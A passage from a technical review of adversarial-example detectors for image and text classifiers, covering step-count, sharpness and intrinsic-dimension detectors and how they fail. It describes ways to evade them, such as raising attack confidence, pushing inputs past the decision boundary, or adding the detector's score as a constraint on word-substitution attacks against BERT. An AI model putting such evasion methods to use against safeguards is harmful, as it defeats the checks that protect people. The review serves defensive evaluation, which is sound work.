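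The step size matters for any such count. When Durgule ran PGD on clean Fashion-MNIST images, the ordinary network's labels for most of them changed at the first step, so the count would be almost useless to a detector with the same settings.

Yu, Hu and colleagues reject images that take too many steps to flip, while Zhao and colleagues reject images that take too few. They disagree partly because they consider different adversarial images. An attack that stops at the boundary leaves its images close to it, while an attack that makes its images stable under noise leaves them farther away. The number of steps also depends on the target class. Yu, Hu and colleagues report that the search for any other class on ImageNet took 4.5 seconds for clean images and 0.14 seconds for PGD images. The adversarial images flipped faster, as Zhao and colleagues would expect, which probably explains why the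 $K_u$ test caught almost none of them in the table above.

An attacker can evade a minimum step count by pushing the image further past the boundary. The CLEVER scores suggest this, since images from the fast gradient sign method, which doesn't stop at the boundary, scored much closer to clean images than images from Carlini and Wagner's attack did. Zhao and colleagues therefore combine their detector with a second defence. On CIFAR-10, adding adversarial training reduced the success rate of their adaptive attacks from 72% to 0%. On MNIST, adding a second detector for large changes reduced it from 100% to 0%. The paper's abstract reports the 0% for CIFAR-10 without mentioning adversarial training.

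Setting both a minimum and a maximum step count wouldn't solve the problem, because the attacker would then aim for the range in between, where the clean images are. Based on earlier detectors, *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that sampling points around an image is likely to work better than using its distance to the boundary alone. The ImageNet table gives little support for relying on noise alone, since the noise test caught only 6.6% of the adaptive attacks at the highest learning rate.

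### The study of ten detectors

Promising detectors have been failing retests since 2017, when Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and evaded all of them. Against attackers who knew the detector, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

Six of the detectors were less effective than their designers believed, even against a static attacker using a strong attack. One of these, a small network attached to the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of images from simple attacks. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, it caught 81% at a false-positive rate of 28%.

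Some detectors relied on quirks of the data. One checked for unusual values in the last principal components of an image, the directions in which the training images vary least. This worked on MNIST because the border pixels of handwritten digits are almost always zero, and attacks change them slightly. There was no such difference on CIFAR-10. Another detector was based on the assumption that an adversarial image's features would be rare among training images of the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial images looked more typical than the originals.

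The detector that held up best was similar to the noise test. It switches off random parts of the network, a technique called dropout, and flags images whose predictions vary. It looked fairly good against the first adaptive attack, catching 60% of the adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner traced the attack's failures to a poorly scaled loss, replaced it, and then succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the new attack needed changes about five times larger than on an undefended model, but they were still invisible to people.

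They conclude that no known property intrinsically separates adversarial images from ordinary ones. The study covers only ten proposals, so it can't rule out that such a property exists. But it shows that a difference found in images made by existing attacks may come from those attacks, and can disappear once an attacker has a reason to remove it. They also recommend reporting the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate, a much stricter standard than the 10% and 20% that Yu, Hu and colleagues used two years later.

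### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr's argument in the first section, that a detector robust at distance $\epsilon$ yields a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$, suggests that these failures are not due to chance alone. He also proves the converse.

That detector rejects an image if any point within $\epsilon/2$ of it gets a different label. Suppose an attacker moves a clean image by at most $\epsilon$ and the detector accepts the result. The midpoint between the two images is within $\epsilon/2$ of both. The classifier labels the midpoint correctly because it is that close to the clean image, and the accepted image must have the same label as the midpoint, so its label is correct too. The detector also rejects every clean image that has a differently labelled point within $\epsilon/2$.

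The factor of two also appears in error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. A detector can thus at most double the distance, and it does not avoid the difficulty of robust classification.

However, both constructions rely on an impractically slow search, so a fast robust detector could exist even if every equally robust classifier were slow. Tramèr doubts that this difference in speed helps detectors much, though he acknowledges that the question is open. Adversarially trained networks can already resist attacks on all their CIFAR-10 training images, so they seem to lack data more than computing power, and his constructions need no extra data.

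Certified defences, whose robustness is proven, provide some support. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier he cites reaches 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector reaches 37% at 8/255, which closely matches the factor of two.

To compare published detectors with classifiers, he uses a rough lower bound:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\geq\; 1 - (\text{false-positive rate} + \text{missed attacks} + \text{ordinary errors})$$

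For the detector by Yu, Hu and colleagues on ImageNet, this gives 7% at 26/255, while the best classifier he lists reaches 5% at half that distance. The claim was only slightly too good, so the check alone would hardly have exposed it, but the detector failed completely in the retest. The claim for a related noise-based detector on CIFAR-10 was 66%, below the best classifier's 79%, and that detector also failed in the 2020 retest. The check can give reason to doubt a claim, but a detector that passes it still needs to be tested with a strong attack.

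The check is more informative for the 0% attack success that Zhao and colleagues report on CIFAR-10. If that result held in the worst case, it would imply a classifier that fails under attack only on images whose clean versions the system already rejects or misclassifies. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached only 85% accuracy under attack, even at a perturbation size of 2/255.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

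*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the same cycle of new defences and successful attacks, and finds no current defence that combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness. *Learning to Verify* acknowledges that detection can remain as hard as robust classification when the attacker knows everything.

Newer detectors usually come with an adaptive test. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors from one network to another, ends its evaluation with attacks that target the classifier and the detector together. But the designers run these tests themselves, as did the designers of most of the thirteen defences in 2020, and nobody seems to have published an independent retest of the detectors described here.

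*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tests a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. Under the paper's adaptive attack, adding the detector raised the robust accuracy of one adversarially trained classifier from 55.88% to 83.08%. It raised that of a much weaker classifier from 6.84% to 77.44%, so nearly all of the protection in that case came from the detector. The paper seems to count an attack as defeated if the classifier is right or the detector raises an alarm. Tramèr's definition is stricter because it also requires the system to accept and correctly classify the clean original.

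In a test described as adaptive, the attacker may also lack some knowledge of the defence. *GeoDetect* (2026), a detector for models that process images and text together, compares each input with a batch of clean reference examples. In one of its adaptive tests, the attacker knows the model, the type of detector and the score, but optimises against a different reference batch from the one the detector uses. This test is reasonable if the defender can keep the batch secret. A similar handicap gave little protection to the detectors of 2017. Carlini and Wagner evaded the one based on typical features just as easily when they had only 5% of the training data, none of it shared with the defender.

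## Sharpness as a detector for altered text

Most of the detectors described so far examine images, but *Detecting Adversarial Samples through Sharpness of Loss Landscape* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) studies text classifiers. It reports that adversarial texts lie in steep, narrow minima of the predicted-label loss, while ordinary texts lie in flat ones. Walter and colleagues found that PGD carries images past a sharp boundary into flat regions. Both findings can be right despite the apparent contradiction, because attacks on text usually stop much earlier than PGD does.

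### How word-substitution attacks stop

An attacker can change a pixel slightly, but not a word, so many attacks on text classifiers replace words with synonyms. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) tests a typical one, TextFooler, on the language model BERT and several other classifiers. TextFooler first deletes each word in turn to measure how much the classifier's output depends on it. It then tries up to 50 synonyms for the most important word, keeping those that are the same part of speech and, according to a second model, leave the sentence with a similar meaning.

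If any of these synonyms changes the predicted class, the attack uses the one that best preserves the meaning and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the synonym that most lowers the probability of the correct class and moves on to the next word. On IMDB, a set of long film reviews, the attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing an average of 6.1% of the words.

Like a minimum-distance attack on images, TextFooler is not designed to make the model confident in the wrong class. But replacing a whole word is a large step, so some altered texts still land well past the decision boundary.

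### The largest loss increase nearby

A language model first turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers called an embedding. Unlike words, embeddings can vary continuously, so a defender can run PGD on them. Most of the points PGD reaches don't correspond to real words, but detection doesn't require them to.

Let $x_0$ be the embeddings of an incoming text and $y^*$ the class that the model predicts for it. The detector's sharpness score is the largest increase in loss that PGD can find within a small ball:

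$$S(x_0) = \max_{\|x - x_0\|_F \leq \epsilon} L(x, y^*) - L(x_0, y^*)$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Euclidean length of the single vector formed by joining all the embeddings end to end. The detector flags a text whose score exceeds a threshold.

Zheng and colleagues chose this score after plotting the loss around clean and altered texts along two directions. The loss formed a deep, narrow pit around the altered texts and a broad basin around the clean ones. When they ran PGD on the embeddings, the predicted label also changed sooner for altered texts than for clean ones. Zhao and colleagues used the same difference to detect adversarial images by counting attack steps.

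The plots don't show that the altered texts lie in local minima, since a two-dimensional slice omits nearly all directions. The detector's success is evidence against exact minima, because the gradient is zero at a minimum of a smooth surface. PGD started there would never move, and the score would be zero. An altered text just past the boundary more likely lies on a steep slope, where the loss rises quickly towards the boundary.

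### The Frank-Wolfe gap

PGD doesn't get equally close to a peak for every text, which makes the scores hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues therefore track the Frank-Wolfe gap, the largest gain that the local slope still promises anywhere in the ball. It is the same quantity that Wang, Ma and colleagues used to check whether PGD had finished on images, with a ball in place of a box:

$$g(x) = \epsilon\,\|\nabla L(x)\|_F - \langle x - x_0,\, \nabla L(x)\rangle$$

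(The paper prints $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ instead of $\epsilon$, which is correct only if $\epsilon$ is the limit on the squared length.) Here the defender runs the search and centres the ball on the incoming text, so the defender knows every quantity in the formula.

The detector shrinks its steps as the gap falls and stops once the gap is below a chosen level $g_{\min}$. The paper prints this rule for the step size:

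$$\eta_k = \min\left\{0,\; \frac{g_{\min} - g(x_k)}{g_{\min} - g(x_0)}\,\eta_0\right\}$$

At the first step the fraction equals 1, so the rule takes the smaller of 0 and $\eta_0$, which is 0. The search never moves, so every later step is also 0. The accompanying text describes a step size that falls linearly to zero, so the rule evidently should take a maximum. With that correction, if $\eta_0 = 0.03$ and $g_{\min} = 0.1$, a search that starts with a gap of 0.5 takes steps of 0.015 when the gap reaches 0.3.

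A small gap doesn't show that the search has found the highest loss in the ball. The gap limits how much higher the loss could be when the loss surface curves downwards everywhere, but a neural network's surface may not. On other surfaces, the gap can be small wherever the surface is locally flat, including at a local minimum. Zheng and colleagues therefore overstate what the gap measures in a neural network when they describe it as the distance between the current estimate and the global optimum.

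### Results on BERT and RoBERTa

The experiments used BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with a different training procedure. The three datasets were SST-2 (short film reviews), IMDB and AGNews (news items on four topics). For IMDB and AGNews, each test set contained 2,000 clean texts and 2,000 adversarial ones that had fooled the model. For SST-2, Zheng and colleagues built a balanced set from all 1,872 test texts. They chose the detector's settings and thresholds using adversarial texts made from separate validation data.

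Three of the attacks were TextFooler, PWWS (which also swaps in synonyms) and BERT-Attack (which uses BERT to propose replacements). The last, TextFooler-adj, is a stricter version of TextFooler. These are the AUCs:

| Model and dataset | PWWS | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextFooler-adj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 0.917 | 0.928 | 0.954 | 0.751 |
| BERT, IMDB | 0.945 | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.907 |
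| BERT, AGNews | 0.984 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.728 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 0.904 | 0.924 | 0.951 | 0.775 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 0.884 | 0.908 | 0.914 | 0.784 |
| RoBERTa, AGNews | 0.904 | 0.952 | 0.974 | 0.764 |

For the first three attacks, the detector had a higher AUC than every other detector in the comparison for which the paper gives one.

The false-positive rates are less impressive. With the threshold set to catch 95% of adversarial texts, the detector for BERT wrongly flagged 4% to 5% of clean texts on AGNews, 14% to 20% on IMDB and 16% to 32% on SST-2. Even on AGNews, the detector is only about as good as the hypothetical one in the first section, for which 0.2% of alarms were correct when 1 input in 10,000 was adversarial.

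### The stricter attack

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) tested whether altered texts kept their meaning, and introduced TextFooler-adj. People rated how well TextFooler's changes preserved meaning at an average of 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5. In half the cases, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original. TextFooler-adj keeps TextFooler's search but raises the required similarity to a level that people accepted, and adds the grammar checker as a condition.

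The sharpness detector therefore does best on attacks that often produce clumsy or changed text, and worse on TextFooler-adj, the attack that best fits the definition of an adversarial input. On BERT, its AUC against this attack was 0.751 on SST-2 and 0.728 on AGNews, slightly below the 0.771 and 0.732 of older detectors. However, the stricter conditions also lowered the attack's success rate from over 80% to under 20%.

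The SST-2 figure may also be imprecise. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark for such detectors in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, but left out TextFooler-adj on SST-2 because the attack succeeded on only about 80 of 1,700 texts. If Zheng and colleagues had a similar number of successful attacks, the margin of error on their AUC would be roughly 0.07.

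The sharpness paper doesn't explain why sharpness works less well here, beyond noting that the stricter limits make the texts less detectable. Perhaps an attack with so little freedom succeeds mainly on texts that were already near the decision boundary. Yoo and colleagues describe two ways to build a test set, one of which uses the originals of the altered texts as the clean examples. If so, many of the clean texts in that kind of set would also be sharp. The sharpness paper doesn't specify which method it used.

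### What the convergence rule adds

Zheng and colleagues retested the detector on BERT-Attack without the adaptive step size to see how much that step size contributes. The last column shows RDE, Yoo and colleagues' detector, which flags texts whose features are rare among training texts of the predicted class.

| Dataset | AUC with adaptive steps | AUC without | AUC of RDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.954 | 0.811 | 0.859 |
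| IMDB | 0.957 | 0.896 | 0.927 |
| AGNews | 0.987 | 0.924 | 0.946 |

Without the adaptive steps, the sharpness score did worse than RDE on all three datasets. Its advantage therefore comes from the convergence rule and not from the loss increase alone.

Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a fairer comparison between texts, but the rule may also work by measuring the model's confidence. The gradient of the predicted-label loss shrinks as confidence grows, and the gap shrinks with it. With two classes and everything else equal, the starting gap for a text whose predicted class has a probability of 0.999 is 500 times smaller than for a text on the decision boundary. If that gap is already below $g_{\min}$, the search stops at once and the score is zero. PGD ignores the size of the gradient, so with fixed steps it would have moved the same text as far as any other and might have raised its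 loss considerably.

Zheng and colleagues didn't compare the detector with a natural baseline, a simple threshold on the model's top probability. In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) tested that threshold against TextFooler on BERT and measured an AUC of 0.880 on SST-2 and 0.975 on AGNews. The sharpness detector's AUCs are 0.928 and 0.988.

This comparison between papers is rough, because RDE scored 0.865 and 0.970 in the tests by Yin and colleagues but 0.801 and 0.945 in those by Zheng and colleagues. These differences are larger than those between the sharpness detector and the simple threshold, so it isn't clear that sharpness adds anything beyond confidence for texts whose alteration stops at the boundary.

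### Attacks that continue past the boundary

Zheng and colleagues give two reasons for the sharpness of adversarial texts. Training lowers the loss on ordinary texts, which moves them away from the boundary, and attacks stop as soon as they fool the model. The second reason depends on a choice the attacker can easily change.

Yin and colleagues made that change by letting four attacks continue until the model gave the wrong class a probability of at least 0.9 (or 0.7 on one dataset). The model then classified the altered texts about as confidently as clean ones. Human ratings and a grammar checker showed little difference in quality. On SST-2, for example, the average rating for preserving the meaning fell only from 3.96 to 3.90 out of 5.

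The detection rate fell much more. The table shows the share of TextFooler's texts that the detector caught on BERT at a 10% false-positive rate, first when the attack stopped as soon as the label flipped and then when it continued. Yelp is a dataset of restaurant reviews.

| Detector | SST-2 | AGNews | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low top probability | 64.0%, then 31.2% | 95.2%, then 82.0% | 73.9%, then 66.0% |
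| RDE | 62.9%, then 31.9% | 96.0%, then 71.9% | 72.0%, then 31.5% |
| ADDMU | 67.1%, then 62.0% | 99.2%, then 97.5% | 78.7%, then 72.8% |

The top probability still detects many of these texts on AGNews, presumably because it is well above 0.9 for most clean news items.

Yin and colleagues misleadingly describe the older detectors as worse than random guessing on high-confidence texts. They compare the detectors' F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, to a score of 50 for guessing. But guessing at a 10% false-positive rate would catch only 10% of the altered texts, and RDE caught three to seven times as many in the table. Its AUC on the same texts was between 0.815 and 0.925.

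Their own detector, ADDMU, combines two measurements. It hides random words in up to 100 copies of the text and averages how much probability the predicted class loses. It also runs the model ten times with random parts switched off and measures how much the output varies. ADDMU held up better than the other detectors, so a model's predictions on altered texts can remain unusually unstable even after it has become confident in them. Some of the texts ADDMU missed were hardly adversarial, because the attack had changed the sentiment itself. For the BAE attack on SST-2, people judged that the change had reversed the sentiment in 60% of the missed texts, as when "a bright sheen" became "a bad sheen".

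Neither paper tested the sharpness detector on high-confidence texts. Zheng and colleagues report no adaptive attacks, so their results apply only to static attackers.

An attacker with access to the model could also target the score directly. TextFooler already tries replacement words one at a time and rejects those that break its rules. The attacker could add a rule that the final text's sharpness must be below the threshold. This doesn't require a gradient of the score, so gradient masking wouldn't prevent it. It would also take fairly little compute, since the attack needs to score only replacements that change the label, and each score takes at most ten gradient steps in the published settings. It is unknown how often texts exist that both change the label and meet this rule.

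### Why texts look sharp and images look flat

The two studies probably differ mainly in where their attacks stop. Relative sharpness peaks at about the point where the label flips. TextFooler returns the first text that fools the model, so it would stop near the peak, while a full PGD run would end far beyond it.

Measurements by Yin and colleagues indirectly support this explanation. Among texts from ordinary attacks, RDE mostly detected those whose two most probable classes had similar probabilities, and mostly missed those where one class was clearly the most probable.

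The two studies also measure different things. Relative sharpness measures the curvature of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights and ignores the slope. The text detector measures how far the loss rises when the embeddings change, so a steep slope gives a high score even if the loss has no curvature.

In a simple case the two measures still behave alike. Suppose there are two classes, and the search can reduce the predicted class's lead by 2 logits within the ball. The table shows the confidence sum, which is the part of relative sharpness that depends on the predicted probabilities, and the resulting increase in loss:

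| Probability of the predicted class | Confidence sum | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.062 |
| 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.006 |

Both fall more than 200-fold between the first row and the last. If real models behave like this, the text detector's score would also fall as an attack pushed the text further into the wrong class.

The measures disagree when the logits change steeply. Suppose the wrong class leads by 10 logits, but the search can reduce that lead by 15. The confidence sum is about 0.0001, which counts as extremely flat. Yet the search can reverse the prediction and raise the loss by 5, so the text detector would give a high score. This might happen with an altered text if the model is confident about it but small changes to its embeddings still undo the attack.

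Walter and colleagues' argument that flatness in the last layer carries back to earlier layers doesn't rule this out, because the argument fails for transformers such as BERT. They suggest looking for flatness in images, but for language models they suggest detecting jailbreak prompts by their sharpness.

A detector's designer therefore can't assume that adversarial inputs are sharp or flat without specifying the attack and the measure. *GradID*, covered in the next section, applies the text finding to images, including some made by PGD with the same limit, step size and number of steps that led to flat regions in Walter and colleagues' main experiment.

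### An experiment that would test the explanation

Text attack algorithms stop when the label flips, and Yin and colleagues have shown that continuing past that point weakens several other detectors. It is still an inference that the sharpness score would also fall and that this explains why the two studies disagree.

A direct test would use one model, one detector and attacks of rising confidence. For example, it could run TextFooler on BERT with the AGNews data and require a probability of at least 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 for the wrong class. It would compute the loss increase and relative sharpness for every altered text and for the same set of clean texts, with the ball size and $g_{\min}$ fixed. The comparison should include only texts that the attack can push to the highest level, since otherwise each higher level would contain a different and probably easier set of texts. Comparing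 the results with a plain threshold on the top probability would show how much of any change is due to confidence alone.

If the stopping point explains the disagreement, both measures should start above the clean level and fall towards or below it. If relative sharpness falls but the loss increase stays high, the choice of measure matters more than the stopping point, and the text detector may be harder to evade than the argument from confidence implies. Computing both measures at every step of PGD on an image classifier would complete the comparison, because an image can cross the boundary in small steps that aren't possible with text.

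## Intrinsic dimension of activations and gradients

*GradID*, the 2025 detector by Razmjoo and colleagues, is based on the premise that adversarial inputs lie in sharp minima. It computes a gradient for each input and estimates the intrinsic dimension of a set of these gradients, which is roughly the number of independent ways they vary. It does not measure slope or curvature. Earlier detectors estimated the intrinsic dimension of a network's activations, and attackers found a simple way to evade them.

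### Estimating a dimension from distances

A coiled wire sits in three-dimensional space, but one number is enough to locate a point along it, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* that a finite set of points has no intrinsic dimension of its own, because one could always draw a single curve through them. An estimator therefore has to infer the underlying shape from a sample.

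Nearest-neighbour estimators use the fact that doubling the radius around a point on a line doubles the number of neighbours inside it, while on a plane it quadruples the number. In $d$ dimensions the number grows by a factor of $2^d$, so when $d$ is large, most neighbours are at almost the same distance. Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, derived an estimator from the distances $r_1 \leq \dots \leq r_k$ to a point's $k$ nearest neighbours:

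$$\hat d = \left(\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \ln\frac{r_k}{r_j}\right)^{-1}$$

Suppose a point's four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. The logarithms of 4/1, 4/2 and 4/3 are 1.39, 0.69 and 0.29. Their average is 0.79, so the estimated dimension is 1/0.79, or about 1.3. If the point moves away until the same neighbours are at distances 11, 12, 13 and 14, the average falls to 0.16 and the estimate rises to 6.4, although the neighbours haven't moved. A high estimate can therefore just mean that a point is isolated.

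The TwoNN estimator, introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018), uses only the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ of each point's distances to its second and first nearest neighbours. If the density of points is about constant out to the second neighbour, the probability that $\mu$ exceeds a value $m$ is $m^{-d}$, where $d$ is the intrinsic dimension. On a line, half the points have a second neighbour at least twice as far away as the first. In ten dimensions, the second neighbour of a typical point is only 7% farther away than the first. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to sort the ratios, fit a line to them on a logarithmic scale and take its slope as the dimension.

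### Higher dimension in hidden layers

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, applied the first kind of estimate to single images. They reasoned that ordinary photographs lie near low-dimensional surfaces, while an attack can change every pixel and so push an image off its surface. The altered image's neighbours should then come from several surfaces and together span more dimensions.

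Ma and colleagues' detector compares an incoming image with 100 clean ones. At each layer of the network, it estimates intrinsic dimension from the distances between the image's activations and the 20 or 30 nearest sets of clean activations. (They divide by $k$ instead of $k-1$, which scales every estimate equally.) Their CIFAR-10 network yields 26 estimates per image, which a logistic regression trained on adversarial, clean and randomly noised images combines into one score. They acknowledge that estimates from such small samples are unstable, but the classifier can still work if the estimates differ between adversarial and other images.

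For Carlini and Wagner's attack, the AUC was 0.992 on MNIST, 0.989 on CIFAR-10 and 0.976 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The best combination of two older measures reached 0.954, 0.938 and 0.907. For an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.825 when the attack stopped as soon as the label flipped, but 0.998 when it continued for 50 steps.

Ma and colleagues present the method mainly as a way to describe adversarial inputs, not as a complete defence. They did test it against an adaptive version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, with the dimension estimate added to the attack's objective. The adaptive attack failed on all 1,000 images in each dataset.

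### Confident attacks get through

An attacker doesn't need that extra term, because raising the confidence setting in the ordinary attack is enough. In the tests by Shan and colleagues, covered in the section on trapdoors, the detector caught between 81% and 91% of the adversarial images at a confidence of 0, depending on the dataset, with a 5% false-positive rate. Raising the confidence to 50 brought the detection rate below 2%.

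Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, checked whether training on confident attacks solves the problem. They trained a separate detector for each confidence setting and tested it on the same attack at that setting. On CIFAR-10, the detection rate still fell from 89.2% at confidence 0 to 40.4% at confidence 40, and the AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.83. A detector trained on a mixture of settings caught fewer than 45% of the images at every setting.

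The likely reason is that a more confident attack moves the image closer to the clean ones at the softmax layer, where Ma and colleagues found the clearest difference on CIFAR-10. Most clean images have one probability close to 1, while an image just past the boundary has two near one half. This isolates it from the clean images and raises its estimated dimension. But confidence can't be the whole explanation, since the 50-step attack also pushes images well past the boundary and was the easiest to detect. Perhaps that attack distorts the inner layers more than Carlini and Wagner's, which keeps the change to the image as small as possible.

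Ma and colleagues designed an adaptive attack to beat the detector, but the confident attack did much better without taking the detector into account. The adaptive attack was therefore probably hard to optimise. An image's nearest neighbours change as the attack alters the image, and *GeoDetect* warns that this can produce misleading gradients.

### From activations to gradients

*GradID* uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of the network's last layer. The paper calls its subject the input loss landscape, but these gradients describe how the loss changes with the weights rather than with the input. Its hypothesis is that the gradients of adversarial inputs have a lower intrinsic dimension than those of natural inputs. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding of a higher dimension, because the two methods measure different things.

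The batch version classifies a whole group of inputs, such as all inputs from one client. It estimates the dimension of the group's gradients and compares it with the dimension for natural data. Plots for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 show a clear separation between natural and adversarial groups. Classifying a group is easier than classifying one input because many adversarial gradients contribute to the same estimate.

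The single-input version works as follows:

1. Compute the gradients of a reference set of clean images (50 in the SVHN test) and estimate their dimension.
2. Compute the gradient of the incoming input, add it to the set and estimate the dimension again.
3. Flag the input if the new estimate is below the 10th percentile or above the 90th percentile of the values for clean inputs.

Razmjoo and colleagues tested this version on CIFAR-10 and on 4,952 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They used ResNet-18 for both, and set the thresholds with 1,000 clean images from each dataset. These are the detection rates:

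| Attack | CIFAR-10 | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 96.4% | 93.9% |
| PGD | 100.0% | 95.3% |
| Basic iterative method | 98.4% | 86.2% |
| DeepFool | 92.7% | 85.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100.0% | 87.6% |

On SVHN, they report an overall accuracy of 85.4% against PGD and AutoAttack.

These results don't directly test the hypothesis of a lower dimension. Adding one gradient to a set of 50 changes the average estimate only slightly, and can raise or lower it. If the new gradient is far from all the others, the estimate at that point will be high, as in the worked example. The detector flags changes in both directions, so a high detection rate could come from isolated gradients that raise the estimate. If adversarial inputs always lowered the estimate, the upper threshold would only add false alarms.

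The estimates are also doubtful as measurements of dimension. The last layer of a ResNet-18 with ten classes has 5,120 weights, but any 50 points fit into a flat space of 49 dimensions. *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (2026) notes that nearest-neighbour methods perform poorly on high-dimensional data in general. For CIFAR-10, Razmjoo and colleagues first compress each gradient to ten numbers, which makes the estimate more stable but limits the dimension to at most ten.

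For COCO, *GradID* uses TwoNN without compression, but replaces the usual formula with the average of $1/\ln\mu$ over all points. Suppose four points have ratios $\mu$ of 1.01, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. Their values of $1/\ln\mu$ are 100.5, 5.5, 2.5 and 1.4, which average 27.5, nearly all of it due to the first point. The standard maximum-likelihood estimate, one of several in the *intRinsic* (2021) software package, divides the number of points by the sum of the logarithms, which gives 3.1. Under TwoNN's assumptions, the average in *GradID* has an infinite expected value because ratios very close to 1 are too common. An isolated gradient tends to have such a ratio, so it could change the score a great deal.

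### Which label does the detector use?

Computing the gradient of the loss requires a label, and the single-input algorithm takes an image and its label, $(x^*, y^*)$, as input. It doesn't specify whether $y^*$ is the correct class or the one the model predicts, but a deployed detector has only the prediction.

The choice matters a great deal for the last layer. In the notation of the section on relative sharpness, the gradient for the weights of class $j$ is $(p_j - y_j)\,\phi$, with $\phi$ for the image's features. The length of the whole gradient is therefore

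$$\|\nabla_w L\| = \|p - y\| \cdot \|\phi\|$$

The model gives the cat photograph from the first section a probability of 0.98 for "cat", so the first factor is about 0.02. It gives the confidently misclassified version a probability of 0.98 for "dog". The factor is then 1.39, about 60 times larger, if the label is still "cat", but about 0.02 again if the label is the prediction, "dog".

If the gradients were computed with the correct label, adversarial gradients would stand out because the model is wrong, which anyone with that label could see by comparing it with the prediction. These detection rates would not carry over to a deployed system. If Razmjoo and colleagues used the predicted label, the results are more interesting, because the large difference in gradient length disappears.

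The last-layer gradient adds no information about the image beyond the features and the predicted label, because the last layer computes the probabilities from the features. An attacker could try to give an altered cat photograph nearly the same features as a real photograph of a dog. If this succeeds, the two images have nearly the same last-layer gradient, and no estimate of dimension can tell them apart. Razmjoo and colleagues focus on non-adaptive attacks and leave robustness against adaptive ones to future work.

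### False alarms and weak attacks

The thresholds also determine the false-positive rate. If new clean inputs resemble those used for calibration, 10% of them will fall below the lower threshold and 10% above the upper one, so the detector will flag about one clean image in five, or about 1,800 of the 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images not used for calibration. The tables for CIFAR-10 and COCO omit these false alarms and give only detection rates. Because attacks are rare in practice, a larger share of alarms would be false than in a test with many attacks.

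The SVHN accuracy does include clean images. If half the test inputs were clean and the detector flagged 20% of those, an overall accuracy of 85.4% implies that it caught about 91% of the attacks. It isn't clear how the thresholds were set in this test, because the paper takes the percentiles from the dimension of the reference set, which is a single number.

Some of the attacks are also weak. In the CIFAR-10 and COCO tests, PGD could change each pixel value by at most 0.01, or about 2.6 of 255 brightness levels, but its step size was 0.02. Each step can therefore move a pixel from one limit to the other, so the search never converges. The abstract lists AutoAttack among the attacks the detector handles. The SVHN test includes it, but neither table does.

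The tables also list ten other detectors, using figures that Razmjoo and colleagues took from another publication. The best of these detectors caught 86.9% of fast gradient sign method images on CIFAR-10. Without a common false-positive rate, the comparison doesn't show which detector is better.

### Dimension-based detectors in 2026

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of *GradID*. The closest work from 2026, *GeoDetect*, measures activations rather than gradients, using local intrinsic dimensionality and three related measures. Local intrinsic dimensionality had an AUC between 0.97 and 1.00 for detecting static attacks on CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, when the task was to match photographs with captions.

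The paper concludes that the detector is robust to adaptive attacks, but its results are uneven. In the adaptive test with a separate reference batch, the AUC for dimension stayed above 0.70 in 18 of 20 combinations of model, dataset and attack. In one of the others, it fell from 0.994 to 0.316, so the altered images usually scored as more normal than clean ones. A simpler score, the average distance to the ten nearest neighbours, fell to between 0.50 and 0.74.

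In five of the 20 combinations, the detector did better against the adaptive attack than against the static one, so an attacker would use the static attack in those cases. For example, when the attack targeted the combined image and text features of the ALBEF model, the AUC was 0.743 against the static attack and 0.898 against the adaptive one.

In *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026) measured intrinsic dimension in two speech models, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0. Both PGD attacks and ordinary noise raised it. In wav2vec 2.0, background babble as loud as the speech raised the average dimension by 7.51, while an equally loud attack on the transcription raised it by 6.21.

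A logistic regression on the estimates from all 12 layers still separated attacks from ordinary noise, with an AUC between 0.78 and 1.00. It worked perfectly on the loudest attacks and less well on quieter ones. With WavLM and attacks at a tenth of the speech's amplitude, 28% of the attacks seriously damaged the transcript. A detection threshold that caught 95% of all attacks at that level also flagged 20% of the recordings with only ordinary noise.

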